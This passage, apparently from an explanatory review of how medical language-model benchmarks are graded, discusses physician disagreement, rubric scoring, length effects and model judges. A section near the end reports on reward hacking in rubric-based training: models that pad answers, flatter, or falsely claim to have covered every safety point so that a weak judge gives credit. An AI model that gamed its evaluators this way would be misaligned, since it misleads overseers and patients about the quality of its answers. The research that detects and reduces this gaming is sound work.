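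Missing information had the clearest effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these groups:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

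Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55. Real medical ambiguity multiplied them by 1.01. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

A physician who assumes that the woman on warfarin wants a painkiller for two days may not object if the answer omits the INR warning, while one who assumes six months will. If she had asked whether glucosamine helps arthritis, a criterion might only require the answer to say that the evidence is mixed. Physicians could agree that it did while holding different views on glucosamine. This would explain why medical ambiguity had no measured effect. It also suggests that some of the apparent effect of missing information may come from the criteria used with those questions, because criteria about seeking context had the highest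 disagreement of any group, 30.0%, and criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest, 19.2%.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most disagreement is structural, because missing information explains only about 3% of its variation. That figure understates the effect. If the questions with missing or unclear information had produced as little disagreement as the others, the overall disagreement rate in this part of the data would have been 13% instead of 19%, almost a third lower. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the difference.

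The percentage explained is low partly because 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so each case shows only whether one pair of physicians happened to agree. Suppose half of all cases had a 5% chance of dividing two physicians and the other half had a 40% chance. The overall rate would be 22.5%, as in HealthBench, but someone who knew the exact chance for every case could explain only about 18% of the variation, and the rest would be luck. The large unexplained share is therefore not evidence of an equally large hidden cause.

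### Disagreement about real patients

Physicians also disagree in ordinary practice, and Borgohain and Mariathas collect several examples. In a 2015 study of breast biopsies, pathologists' diagnoses matched an expert panel's 75.3% of the time overall, but 48% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. In trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28. Radiologists assessing patients in clinical trials disagree in about 30% to 40% of cases. These figures use different measures, but given them, the 22.5% for HealthBench seems unsurprising.

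In another study, pathologists examined the same biopsies twice. For atypia, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent and how much from lasting differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the residual, but this is a guess based on pathology.

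### Discussion and clearer criteria

Hao and colleagues tried to raise agreement by starting with small batches, showing the clinicians where they had differed and revising the criteria with them. The discussions revealed differences that could not be seen from the scores alone. One clinician found it hard to give any positive marks to a reply that was even one-third wrong. Another agreed with most of a staff member's reply but objected to its recommendation of ibuprofen for someone with new urinary symptoms. The clinicians also had to decide whether "correct" meant factually accurate or consistent with the advice they would have given. One said a drug in a reply was not necessarily wrong, but they would generally recommend a different one.

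Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose from 0.30–0.61 across the criteria in the first round to 0.53–0.81 in the last. Discussion probably helped, because the clinicians still graded independently after it. But the last round also had three clinicians instead of two, they no longer knew the source of each reply, and the set of messages was larger. Clarity had replaced conciseness, and empathy had replaced trustworthiness, which clinicians found hard to judge from a patient's point of view. The study cannot show how much each change contributed. To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers would need to randomly assign similar graders to discuss the criteria or not, then have both groups grade the same new answers.

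### Does disagreement set a ceiling?

Disagreement between physicians may limit how often a grader can agree with them. Borgohain and Mariathas similarly argue that disagreement mechanically limits the score a model judge can achieve on HealthBench. If two physicians agree on only 77.5% of cases, the limit for a grader could be 77.5% or higher, depending on why the physicians disagree.

Perhaps every case has a right verdict and each physician independently finds it 87% of the time. Two physicians would then disagree in 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 23% of cases, close to the HealthBench rate. A perfect grader would agree with any one physician 87% of the time, compared with 77% for two physicians. A majority of three physicians would be right about 95% of the time.

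At the other extreme, physicians always agree on 55% of cases and are evenly divided on the remaining 45%. Two physicians would again disagree in about 22.5% of cases, but this time even the best grader could agree with a single physician only 77.5% of the time. A larger panel would not settle the disputed cases, because there would be no majority view.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two scenarios, but two verdicts per case are not enough to tell where. Four physicians per case would reveal the difference, because they would split two against two in about 8% of cases in the first scenario and 17% in the second.

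There is some evidence that a model judge can agree with physicians more closely than physicians agree with each other. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, two groups of physicians had an average macro F1 of 0.77 with each other, while a small model judge trained on physicians' verdicts scored 0.84 against one group and 0.81 against the other. These scores would be unlikely if the physicians' differences were pure chance on evenly divided cases. However, the judge had an advantage because the test apparently used the same cases and criteria as its training, although the answers came from models not included in that training.

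A majority vote also cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel makes. If none of the physicians remembers that regular paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin, they may all agree that Answer A is complete. Adding physicians with the same gap in knowledge would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. With a written criterion about the INR, each physician would look for the warning.

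## Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of written criteria for one question. Its writers decide in advance what a good answer should and must not contain, and give each criterion points according to its importance. A physician or a language model then marks each criterion as met or not met.

### From criteria to a score

A good criterion names something that a grader can find in the response without guessing what the author meant. "Mentions the INR" is too loose, because an answer could mention the test and leave out paracetamol. "Says that regular paracetamol can raise the INR" is clearer. Criteria with positive points describe what the response should do, and criteria with negative points describe mistakes. For the woman on warfarin, a rubric might look like this:

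| Criterion | Points | Answer A |
|---|---:|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 8 | Met |
| Explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 5 | Met |
| Says that regular paracetamol can raise the INR | 4 | Not met |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | 6 | Not met |
| Tells her to stop taking warfarin | −9 | Not met |

"Not met" in the last row is good news, since it means that the response did not make the mistake. The score is

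points of all criteria met, including negative ones / total of all positive points

The positive points add up to 28 and Answer A earns 18 of them, so it scores 18/28 = 0.64.

The weights are a matter of judgement. If the INR warning were worth 8 points instead of 4, Answer A would score 18/32 = 0.56 with the same verdicts. A rubric score therefore reflects the rubric writers' priorities as well as the quality of the answer.

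### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has the best-known medical rubrics. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or clinician, and the model writes the next reply. Zheng and colleagues, who compared HealthBench with their own benchmark, note that models generated most of the conversations and that a typical conversation has 11 criteria.

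The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a documentation page for running the benchmark, gives the example of a reply about starting insulin, which earns 5 points if it "explains indication for insulin therapy" (why the patient needs it). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists five aspects of a reply that the criteria cover: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, understanding of context and following instructions. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader.

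Scores rose quickly in the first year. On HealthBench, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and GPT-5, in its thinking mode, scored 67.2%, according to a chart from OpenAI. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, the same two models scored 0.0% and 46.2%. A model can score zero and still meet some criteria, because HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations, including negative ones, and raises a negative average to zero. GPT-4o probably lost about as many points as it earned, or more. On HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only criteria that at least two physicians validated, GPT-4o already scored 88.7% and GPT-5 scored 95.7%.

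The full benchmark no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reviews medical benchmarks and reruns the promising ones, tested eight current models on it, from Grok 4.3 and the small Qwen3.8 27B to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4 points or less, so the project left HealthBench out of its index. It also excluded three tests of medical knowledge, because the three best models all scored at least 85.

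### HealthBench Professional

The index uses HealthBench Professional instead, a newer OpenAI benchmark of 525 conversations. Physicians wrote them while testing a chat assistant for clinicians, and in about a third of them the physicians were trying to make the assistant fail. The tasks include consultations about patients, medical writing and research.

OpenAI also added a length adjustment that lowers the scores of long responses. Longer responses tend to meet more criteria, so without an adjustment a model can gain points by adding material the reader does not need. *InclusionMed* collected eight responses per conversation from each model and adjusted each of the 4,200 scores before averaging them.

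Developers do not always use the adjusted score in their headline results. The KMed Team at NAVER (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, introduced a medical model small enough for a hospital's own computers and compared it with others in November 2026. These are unadjusted scores for models that reason before answering:

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 |
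| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1 | 66.5 |
| KMed-31B | 51.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.8 | 42.0 |

The KMed team's HealthBench Hard scores are not comparable with OpenAI's, because the KMed team used GPT-5-mini as the judge and OpenAI used GPT-4.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score in the KMed results therefore doesn't show that it performs worse than the older GPT-5 in OpenAI's chart.

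*InclusionMed* gives adjusted scores for newer models by specialty, body system and type of work. A model's overall score must fall within the range of its scores in each breakdown, so GPT-6 Astra's is between 61 and 73 and Claude Opus 5.5's is between 58 and 67. Among the index's ten best models, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. Scores for safety and ethics varied most, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

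### How points offset danger

Suppose another chatbot gives the woman Answer B. It makes all five points in the rubric and then tells her to stop taking warfarin until her knee is better. Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent blood clots, so following this advice could lead to a stroke. Answer B earns 28 points, loses 9 and scores 19/28 = 0.68. It therefore ranks above Answer A, which is incomplete but has no errors.

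A larger penalty would reverse the order. At −11, Answer B would score 17/28 = 0.61. But a reader who saw only that number would think the answer mediocre, not dangerous. The same penalty also lowers the score less when a rubric has more positive points. If the positive criteria were worth 60 points, an answer that met them all and gave the same dangerous advice would score 49/60 = 0.82.

A minimum score is useful against answers that earn a few easy points but miss most of what matters. It does not help with Answer B, because a pass mark of two thirds would fail Answer A and pass Answer B.

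ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, uses a threshold for this purpose. The 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases all have equal weight, and none has negative points. In a pilot, shorter lists missed important content and longer ones got lost in minor details. A response gets no credit unless it meets at least 10 criteria. From there, the score for a response that meets *s* criteria is

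(*s* − 9) / 21

Ten criteria earn 1/21, or 4.8%, and fifteen earn 6/21, or 28.6%. Only a response that meets all 30 gets 100%.

GPT-5.2, the best of 11 models, scored 32.9% on this scale, although it met 52.1% of the criteria. Most of the difference comes from the formula, though Zheng and colleagues present it as a gap in coverage that the average had hidden. A model that met 15.6 criteria on every case would also average 52%, and its threshold score would be 6.6/21 = 31%. Ranking the models by the share of criteria met also gives the same order as ranking them by threshold score.

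To set the threshold of 10 criteria, the researchers had physicians write answers to 285 cases and had other physicians grade those answers. The answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, but the median was 9, so at least half of them would have received no credit.

Most of these answers were probably useful but incomplete, because a physician answering a question does not write down everything a colleague could put on a list of 30 criteria. The same may be true of the physicians' answers on HealthBench, where OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored them. The models may know more than these physicians, but they also write longer and more exhaustive answers.

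Thresholds also magnify differences between graders. Two groups of physicians graded the same ClinConsensus responses. The first, a group of 90, marked 51.0% of the criteria as met, and the second, a group of 45 mostly more senior physicians, marked 54.3%. GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main judge, marked only 36.9%. With 30 criteria, GPT-5.1 would mark about 11 as met and the physicians 15 or 16. With the threshold applied, a response that meets 11 criteria scores 10%, and one that meets 15 scores 29%.

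The table gives each judge's macro F1 against the two cohorts, whose average with each other was 0.77.

| Judge | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless kept GPT-5.1 as the main scorer, because it had not learned from the benchmark's own labels.

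### Vetoes and separate scores for harm

A veto deals with Answer B directly. Rubric writers mark certain criteria as disqualifying, and a response that meets any of them fails, whatever else it contains. "Tells her to stop taking warfarin" would be an obvious candidate.

When a rubric has disqualifying criteria, a single wrong verdict can fail a good answer. Suppose there are five such criteria and the judge wrongly reports a mistake on each of them 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, about 23% of safe answers will fail (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23).

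PhysicianBench, another benchmark in the *InclusionMed* index, has an even stricter rule. Models work in a simulated health record system and pass a case only if they pass every checkpoint. A program verifies some checkpoints, and a judge grades others against a rubric. Gemini 4 Argon passed about 90% of the checkpoints but only 59% of the cases. The case pass rate is more informative if any failed step could harm the patient, but it is too harsh if some of the steps are minor.

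A third approach is to report harm separately, as NOHARM and IatroBench do in different ways. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to rubrics for individual patients. It uses the records of 405 people with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, and divides each patient's care into up to six phases, from the first tests to follow-up. At each decision point, the model sees only what was known at the time.

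The criteria come from templates for what each phase requires, filled in with the patient's own facts. There are 17,688 criteria for 941 decision points, or about 19 per decision point. They fall into five groups, each with its own score: the quality of the decision, use of the evidence, understanding of the patient's current state, faithfulness to the record, and safety.

Separate scores show differences that a total would hide. When models had to choose the first tests, GPT-5.1 and the small HealthGPT-Pro-4B scored almost equally well on using the available evidence (94.3 and 93.1), but their scores for the decision itself were 96.7 and 37.3. For most criteria, graders also recorded whether a failure was an error or an omission. Most failures in determining the stage of the cancer were errors, while omissions were more common in the initial tests and the follow-up.

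But even a separate safety score can hide danger if it is an average. The models' overall safety scores ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100, yet the median model violated at least one safety criterion in 37.6% of cases in the treatment phase and 87.7% in staging. Both can be true because each case has between four and five safety criteria on average. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would still violate at least one in more than a third of cases. The share of cases with a violation is therefore more useful than the average, though it counts a trivial violation the same as a fatal one.

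Zhang and colleagues also changed how they asked the question while keeping the patient and the rubric the same. A broad, open request lowered the quality of decisions for all 30 models. A detailed, checklist-like request raised it, but the answers were less faithful to the record and less safe. A rubric score can therefore depend on how much of the rubric appears in the question. The woman on warfarin asks only whether she can take ibuprofen, so her question contains almost none of it.

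### Rubrics written by a model

Writing criteria is slow, so Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) automated it in *LiveMedBench*. This lets them add new cases every week, which models are less likely to have seen in training. They collect questions from four online medical communities, keep those that a verified physician has answered, and check the physician's advice against medical literature. A small language model then turns the advice into criteria with weights from −10 to 10. At the time of the paper, the benchmark had 2,756 cases, averaging about six criteria each.

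Two physicians checked 292 of these criteria; one accepted 96% as accurate and relevant, and the other 91%. This is good evidence that most of the criteria are sound, but not that the lists are complete. Each criterion can come only from what one physician wrote in a forum. If that physician forgot the INR warning, the rubric will not include it, and a model that gives the warning gets no credit for it. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2, the best of the 38 models, scored only 39.2%.

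LiveMedBench uses the same scoring formula as HealthBench, except that it raises every negative case score to zero before averaging. A response that only told the woman to stop taking warfarin would score −9/28 = −0.32 on HealthBench, but zero on LiveMedBench, the same as an empty response.

On 50 cases, scores from LiveMedBench's rubric-based judge correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' scores. The correlation was 0.26 for a model judge that gave one overall score without a rubric. Yan and colleagues conclude that rubrics bring automatic grading much closer to physicians' judgement.

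The result is weaker than it looks. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.31 to 0.71 for the rubric and from −0.02 to 0.50 for the overall score, so they overlap considerably. The physicians also graded the responses against the same criteria as the rubric judge. The other judge was not given those criteria, but its scores were still compared with grades based on them. A fairer test would compare both judges with the overall opinions of physicians who had not seen the rubric.

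### Good answers the authors did not foresee

Any rubric likewise leaves out content that its writers did not think of. For example, a chatbot might ask the woman whether her knee swelled suddenly, a possible sign of bleeding. This question may be the most valuable sentence in the reply, but the rubric above gives no points for it.

Rubric writers can reduce the problem by studying several good answers before they write the criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated checking in model training, cites an experiment in which a model trained using rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for a model trained using rubrics written without one.

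For part of the training, the KMed team had a model write new criteria based on four other models' answers and the responses it was about to grade. The team told the model not to write criteria that required similarity to any of the four answers. This works in training, where only the comparison between responses to the same question matters. It is harder to do in a benchmark, because a rubric that changes with each response no longer measures all models against one standard.

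### Vague criteria

Two graders can read the same criterion differently. In one ClinConsensus case, a patient with diabetes reported chest tightness and had nearly fainted. Agreement between the two cohorts of physicians, measured by macro F1, was 0.92 on Grok 4.1 Fast's response but 0.25 on Claude Opus 4.6's. Claude's response was broadly sensible, but the disputed criteria required specifics, such as a clear threshold for seeking emergency care or a warning to the patient not to change medication on their own. Physicians disagreed about whether general advice was enough to meet these criteria.

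Some items in the general checklist that ClinConsensus consulted are hard to grade reliably. One asks, "Is the severity of potential harm from the suggested measures low?" Two physicians could easily disagree about what counts as low. Another asks whether the developer has set up a way for users to give feedback, which a grader can't tell from a single response.

Specific wording helps, but the more precise a criterion is, the more it shares the problems of an answer key. "Gives appropriate safety advice" is too vague, while "lists black stools and unexplained bruises" is clear but would require a grader to reject an answer that warned of nosebleeds and blood in the urine instead. The best compromise is probably to state the purpose and give examples, as in "names at least two signs of bleeding, for instance black stools or unexplained bruises".

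### Opinions in place of guidelines

Clear criteria can also rest on weak grounds. Mutisya and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench relies on physicians' opinions instead of the strongest clinical evidence. They argue that this risks turning regional habits and individual preferences into a standard, which would matter most in poorer countries. They want criteria tied to specific versions of clinical guidelines, with a rating of the evidence behind each recommendation.

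Tracing criteria to their sources would make them easier to check, and rubric writers would know which ones to revise when a guideline changed. Some newer benchmarks already do part of this. Senior clinicians audited about a fifth of the ClinConsensus cases against Chinese and international guidelines, and Yan and colleagues discard a case if the literature contradicts any of the physician's advice.

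But guidelines cannot completely replace opinion, because they differ between countries and seldom specify how much a brief reply to a patient should contain. The UK product information supports the INR warning, but it doesn't establish whether an answer about a sore knee must include the warning, or whether the warning should be worth 4 points or 8. It is better for several physicians to make these decisions together and publish their reasons.

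### Length and training

The rubric formula deducts no points for irrelevant sentences unless a criterion penalises padding. If Answer A also listed every common drug that interacts with warfarin, every symptom of bleeding and ten exercises for the knee, it would gain the 6 points for warning signs and lose none for the rest.

In ordinary use, the length of a response can have little effect on its score. Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between length and threshold score. When they compared responses to the same case and allowed for differences between models, the correlation rose to a still modest 0.21.

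The effect is much larger when a developer trains a model on rubric scores. The model writes several responses to a question, a judge grades them against a rubric, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over hundreds of rounds, the model learns to write whatever earns points.

The KMed team compared two ways of calculating this reward. In one, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program added up the points. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. After 200 rounds, the results were:

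| | Criteria marked separately | One overall rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |
| HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

Marking each criterion separately appears to work better than giving an overall rating without the adjustment, but much worse with it. Answers in the version that used separate marking had grown to about twice the length of the others. The team suggests that an overall rating stops rising once an answer is good enough, whereas a sum of points keeps rewarding every additional item. It chose the overall rating for its final model.

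The adjusted figures do not prove that the longer answers were worse, because the size of the deduction is a design choice in the benchmark and no physician or patient compared the two versions. A clinician preparing a treatment plan may want the detail, but the woman on warfarin could easily miss the one instruction she needs in an answer twice as long.

This kind of training improved completeness and context awareness much more than accuracy in the final KMed-31B model. On HealthBench Hard, the version that answers without reasoning first scored 24 points higher than its starting model for completeness and 27 points higher for context awareness, but only 9 points higher for accuracy and 3 points lower for communication quality. The gain in context awareness has a legitimate explanation, because the team had trained the model to notice missing information and ask about it. The team also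 acknowledges that the length adjustment changes the order of models on HealthBench Hard, so KMed-31B ranks first in the table above only without that adjustment.

Training can also exploit a judge's mistakes, raising the model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists padding, flattery and self-praise among the usual tricks. For example, a response might claim to have covered every important safety point, and a judge that doesn't check the claim may give it credit.

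In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) graded the same responses twice with the same rubrics, once with the judge used in training and once with a panel of three stronger models. If only the training judge's scores rise, the model has learned to exploit that judge's errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in medical training with a weak judge, 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit early on were not met. Later in training, the share was 65%.

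There was no such trend with a strong judge, but judges that saw no rubric still preferred the original model's response to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. *Checking the Checkers* takes this to mean that a better judge cannot make up for a bad rubric. This is reasonable, since the trained model could meet more criteria and still write worse answers overall. But model judges without a rubric correlated only weakly with physicians in LiveMedBench, which suggests that they aren't reliable judges of medical quality either. Physicians would have to compare the two sets of answers to settle the question.

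*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar split when it trained a model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench Hard every 20 rounds. The training judge's scores diverged from a stronger judge's, apparently because the model had learned a template that satisfied many criteria at once. As the title suggests, the paper proposes leaving out parts of the rubric during training so that no single template always works.

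Even with better rewards, training for rubrics can weaken a model's other abilities. The KMed report cites an experiment in which such training raised a model's score on HealthBench Hard from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its accuracy on difficult exam questions from 22.4% to 17.6%. The KMed team avoided most of this loss by training separate models for exam questions, diagnosis and conversations, then combining them into one.

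## How language models grade answers, and how closely they agree with physicians

Each new model's HealthBench answers have to be checked against tens of thousands of criteria. Physicians cannot do that every time, so model judges produce nearly all rubric scores. The review *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model judge graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. The time saved is useful only if physicians would accept the judge's grades.

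### What the judge reads and returns

A model judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Of these, 132 relied on carefully written prompts, and only ten trained the judge on examples of grading.

The prompt contains the patient's question, the answer to grade and usually something to grade it against, such as a reference answer, a rubric or passages from a guideline. For one line of the warfarin rubric, it could read:

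> You are grading a chatbot's answer to a 72-year-old patient who takes warfarin and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee.
>
> The answer to grade is: [full text of Answer A]
>
> Decide whether the answer meets this criterion: "Says that regular paracetamol can raise the INR."
>
> Go by the meaning, not the exact words. Do not give credit for a warning that the answer only implies. Explain your decision in one sentence, then write "verdict: met" or "verdict: not met" on the last line.

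A judge might respond that Answer A recommends paracetamol but never mentions the INR, and end with "verdict: not met". A program reads the last line and awards no points for this criterion. It repeats the process for the other five criteria and adds up the points.

Small details in the prompt can change the result. Without the sentence about implied warnings, the judge might accept "Keep to the dose on the label" as an indirect warning, as some physicians would. The order of the output also matters, because a language model writes from beginning to end and a verdict that comes first cannot draw on the explanation that follows. Warner and colleagues moved the explanation ahead of the score in grading prompts they took from an older benchmark suite.

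The program also needs a rule for responses it cannot read. In AI Consilium, Bokov and colleagues let the judge return "not evaluable" and recorded technical failures separately. They never scored a failure as zero, because a fault in the judge should not lower the answer's score.

A judge with no reference answer may be too generous. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, had GPT-4o rate answers from 0 to 5 with and without a reference answer. Every model scored higher without it, by 0.73 points on average. They conclude that the judge needs the reference to catch false claims. Missed false claims are probably the main reason for the difference, but the judge could also have marked down some sound answers for departing from the reference.

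### Scoring, choosing and flagging

A judge that scores one answer at a time returns a number or a verdict such as "met". Scoring answers separately makes it easy to add a new model to a benchmark, because nobody has to grade the older models again. But numbers are harder to use consistently than simple verdicts. Warner and colleagues considered Gemini 3 Flash an excellent judge in general but found it far too lenient when giving numerical scores.

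When the judge chooses between two answers, it doesn't have to decide what deserves a score of 4. But the number of comparisons rises quickly as models are added. Ten models produce 45 pairs of answers to each question, or 90 comparisons if researchers show every pair in both orders. They often do this because judges can favour an answer for its position.

A judge can also check for one particular mistake, such as telling the woman to stop taking warfarin. It should flag Answer B, which tells her to stop, but not Answer A. Such mistakes are rare, so a judge that never flagged anything would still have high accuracy. The judge's sensitivity, the share of real mistakes it flags, is a more useful measure.

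One of the prompts that Warner and colleagues wrote combines scoring and flagging. For open exam questions, the judge compares the response with a reference answer and returns "true" or "false" for four statements:

- The response makes the same main claim as the reference.
- It includes all the details that the question requires.
- It adds claims that could change whether it counts as correct.
- It contains a critical error.

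Under the prompt, missing information alone is not a critical error, so Answer A would pass the last check no matter how dangerous its omissions were. The check on details could catch the missing INR warning, but only if the reference answer included that warning.

### Juries, and how Medmarks chose its judges

A jury consists of several model judges. A program combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote for labels and by averaging for scores. People use juries in the hope that different models make different mistakes. Genovese and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a jury of three smaller models from different families agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, at about an eighth of the price. On one set of trivia questions, kappa was 0.91 for the jury and 0.84 for GPT-4.

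The advantage of juries on trivia, where answers are short facts, does not always carry over to longer medical text. According to the same review, a single judge that reasoned before scoring graded summaries of patients' records better than juries did. A jury, like a panel of physicians, also cannot correct a mistake that all its members make.

For Medmarks, Warner and colleagues used two judge models on almost every open-ended benchmark. To choose the judges, they had ten small and medium-sized models grade the same answers. For the questions on which the models disagreed most, people compared pairs of gradings without knowing which models had produced them. When two models did about equally well, the team picked the cheaper one. GPT-5 mini did best overall, and the team paired it with Grok 4.1 Fast for numerical ratings and with Gemini 3 Flash for most other judgments.

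Reviewing only the questions on which judges disagree is an efficient way to rank them, because the other questions don't distinguish one judge from another. But the ranking doesn't show how often the top judge is right. The judges could also share mistakes on the questions where they agreed, which nobody reviewed.

Warner and colleagues also report, as an "unanticipated benefit and issue", that some newer judges have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers. Suppose the reference answer for the woman on warfarin wrongly claims that paracetamol never affects the INR. A weaker judge would follow the reference and reject a response that warns about the INR, while a stronger one might accept the response. The stronger judge's verdict is better for the patient, but no expert has approved it, and the same judge could overrule a correct reference on another question.

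The prompt for exam questions tells the judge to assume that the reference is correct but often incomplete. But it also lets the judge count a claim as a critical error if the claim conflicts with standard medical knowledge, whatever the reference says. It would be safer for the judge to report any conflict with the reference and let a physician decide which is right.

### A judge for questions about surgery

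Some of the closest agreement with physicians comes from the Mayo Clinic. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery, for example about fasting, medicines and recovery. From March to August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 interactions with the assistant. Two physicians from a group of three sorted each interaction into one of four categories and resolved disagreements by discussion.

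| Physicians' verdict | Interactions | Judge agreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relevant question, good answer | 884 | 832 (94%) |
| Relevant question, poor answer | 324 | 294 (91%) |
| Question outside the assistant's role, handled well | 44 | 42 (95%) |
| Question outside the assistant's role, handled badly | 33 | 28 (85%) |

The judge agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of interactions, with a kappa of 0.85. It had the advantage of following the same steps as the physicians, deciding first whether the question was within the assistant's role and then whether the answer was good. It also received the guideline passages that the assistant had retrieved and could consult a separate collection of approved clinical material. The answers were free text, but the assistant was supposed to base them on approved educational content, so they were much less open-ended than general medical advice. This restriction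 probably explains much of the agreement.

The team refined the judge's prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then used it unchanged on real patients' questions, so tuning on the patients' questions did not inflate the judge's agreement with physicians.

The physicians found 357 faulty responses when both kinds of failure are counted together. The judge flagged 372 responses, including 322 of these. A clinic whose physicians read only the flagged responses would have 71% fewer to read, but it would miss 35 of the faulty ones, about one in ten.

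The judge also flagged 50 responses that the physicians had accepted. Half were relevant but did not answer the exact question, for example about timing, and three lacked a safety precaution or advice on when to seek help. Collaco and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to the judge's stricter standard. The physicians may have been too lenient in some cases, so a disagreement does not always mean the judge was wrong.

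The 95% confidence interval for kappa, 0.82 to 0.88, is too narrow because it treats all 1,285 interactions as independent. The average patient contributed more than eleven of them, presumably often about the same operation. The assistant and the judge also both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may have had the same gaps in knowledge.

### A judge for full second opinions

Bokov and colleagues gave their judge the harder task of grading complete second opinions on difficult published cases, with sections on diagnosis, further tests, treatment and safety. The judge scored up to eight qualities from 0 to 3, using a separate prompt for each quality that described what every score meant. For comparison, six physicians rated opinions on the same scale without knowing which method had produced them.

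The researchers reserved 110 cases for calibrating the judge, using 80 to tune the prompts and 30 to check the result. For each quality, a language model wrote 25 variants of a short extra instruction, and the researchers kept the one that brought the judge's scores closest to the physicians'. On the 30 checking cases, the average error fell from 0.86 points without extra instructions to 0.78 with the chosen ones. The table compares the best starting instruction with the best variant for five of the qualities.

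| Quality | Error before (points) | Error after (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Factual accuracy | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Plan for tests and treatment | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

An average would have hidden the fact that safety did not improve. The final conclusion was worse still. A judge that gave every opinion 1.5 points could never be off by more than 1.5, so an error of 1.67 is worse than a fixed guess in the middle of the scale. (The measure includes a penalty, possibly for missing scores, which may have raised the figure.)

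Even the improvements are uncertain. The published averages and spreads exactly match what three runs on six or nine ratings per quality would give, which suggests that the check used about three cases rather than all 30.

Better instructions also helped in a study of 94 medical answers described by Genovese and colleagues. A GPT-4o judge had an average error of 1.20 points, again on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding graded examples to the prompt reduced the error to 0.94, and adding detailed scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. However, the study compared the judge's scores with those of a single reviewer, so the improvement may partly reflect that person's habits.

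### How agreement varies with the task

The review by Li and colleagues shows that these results depend heavily on the judge's task. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, and correlations between scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies.

| What the judge assessed | Measure | Result |
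|---|---|---:|
| Multiple-choice questions based on guidelines | Raw agreement | 0.96 |
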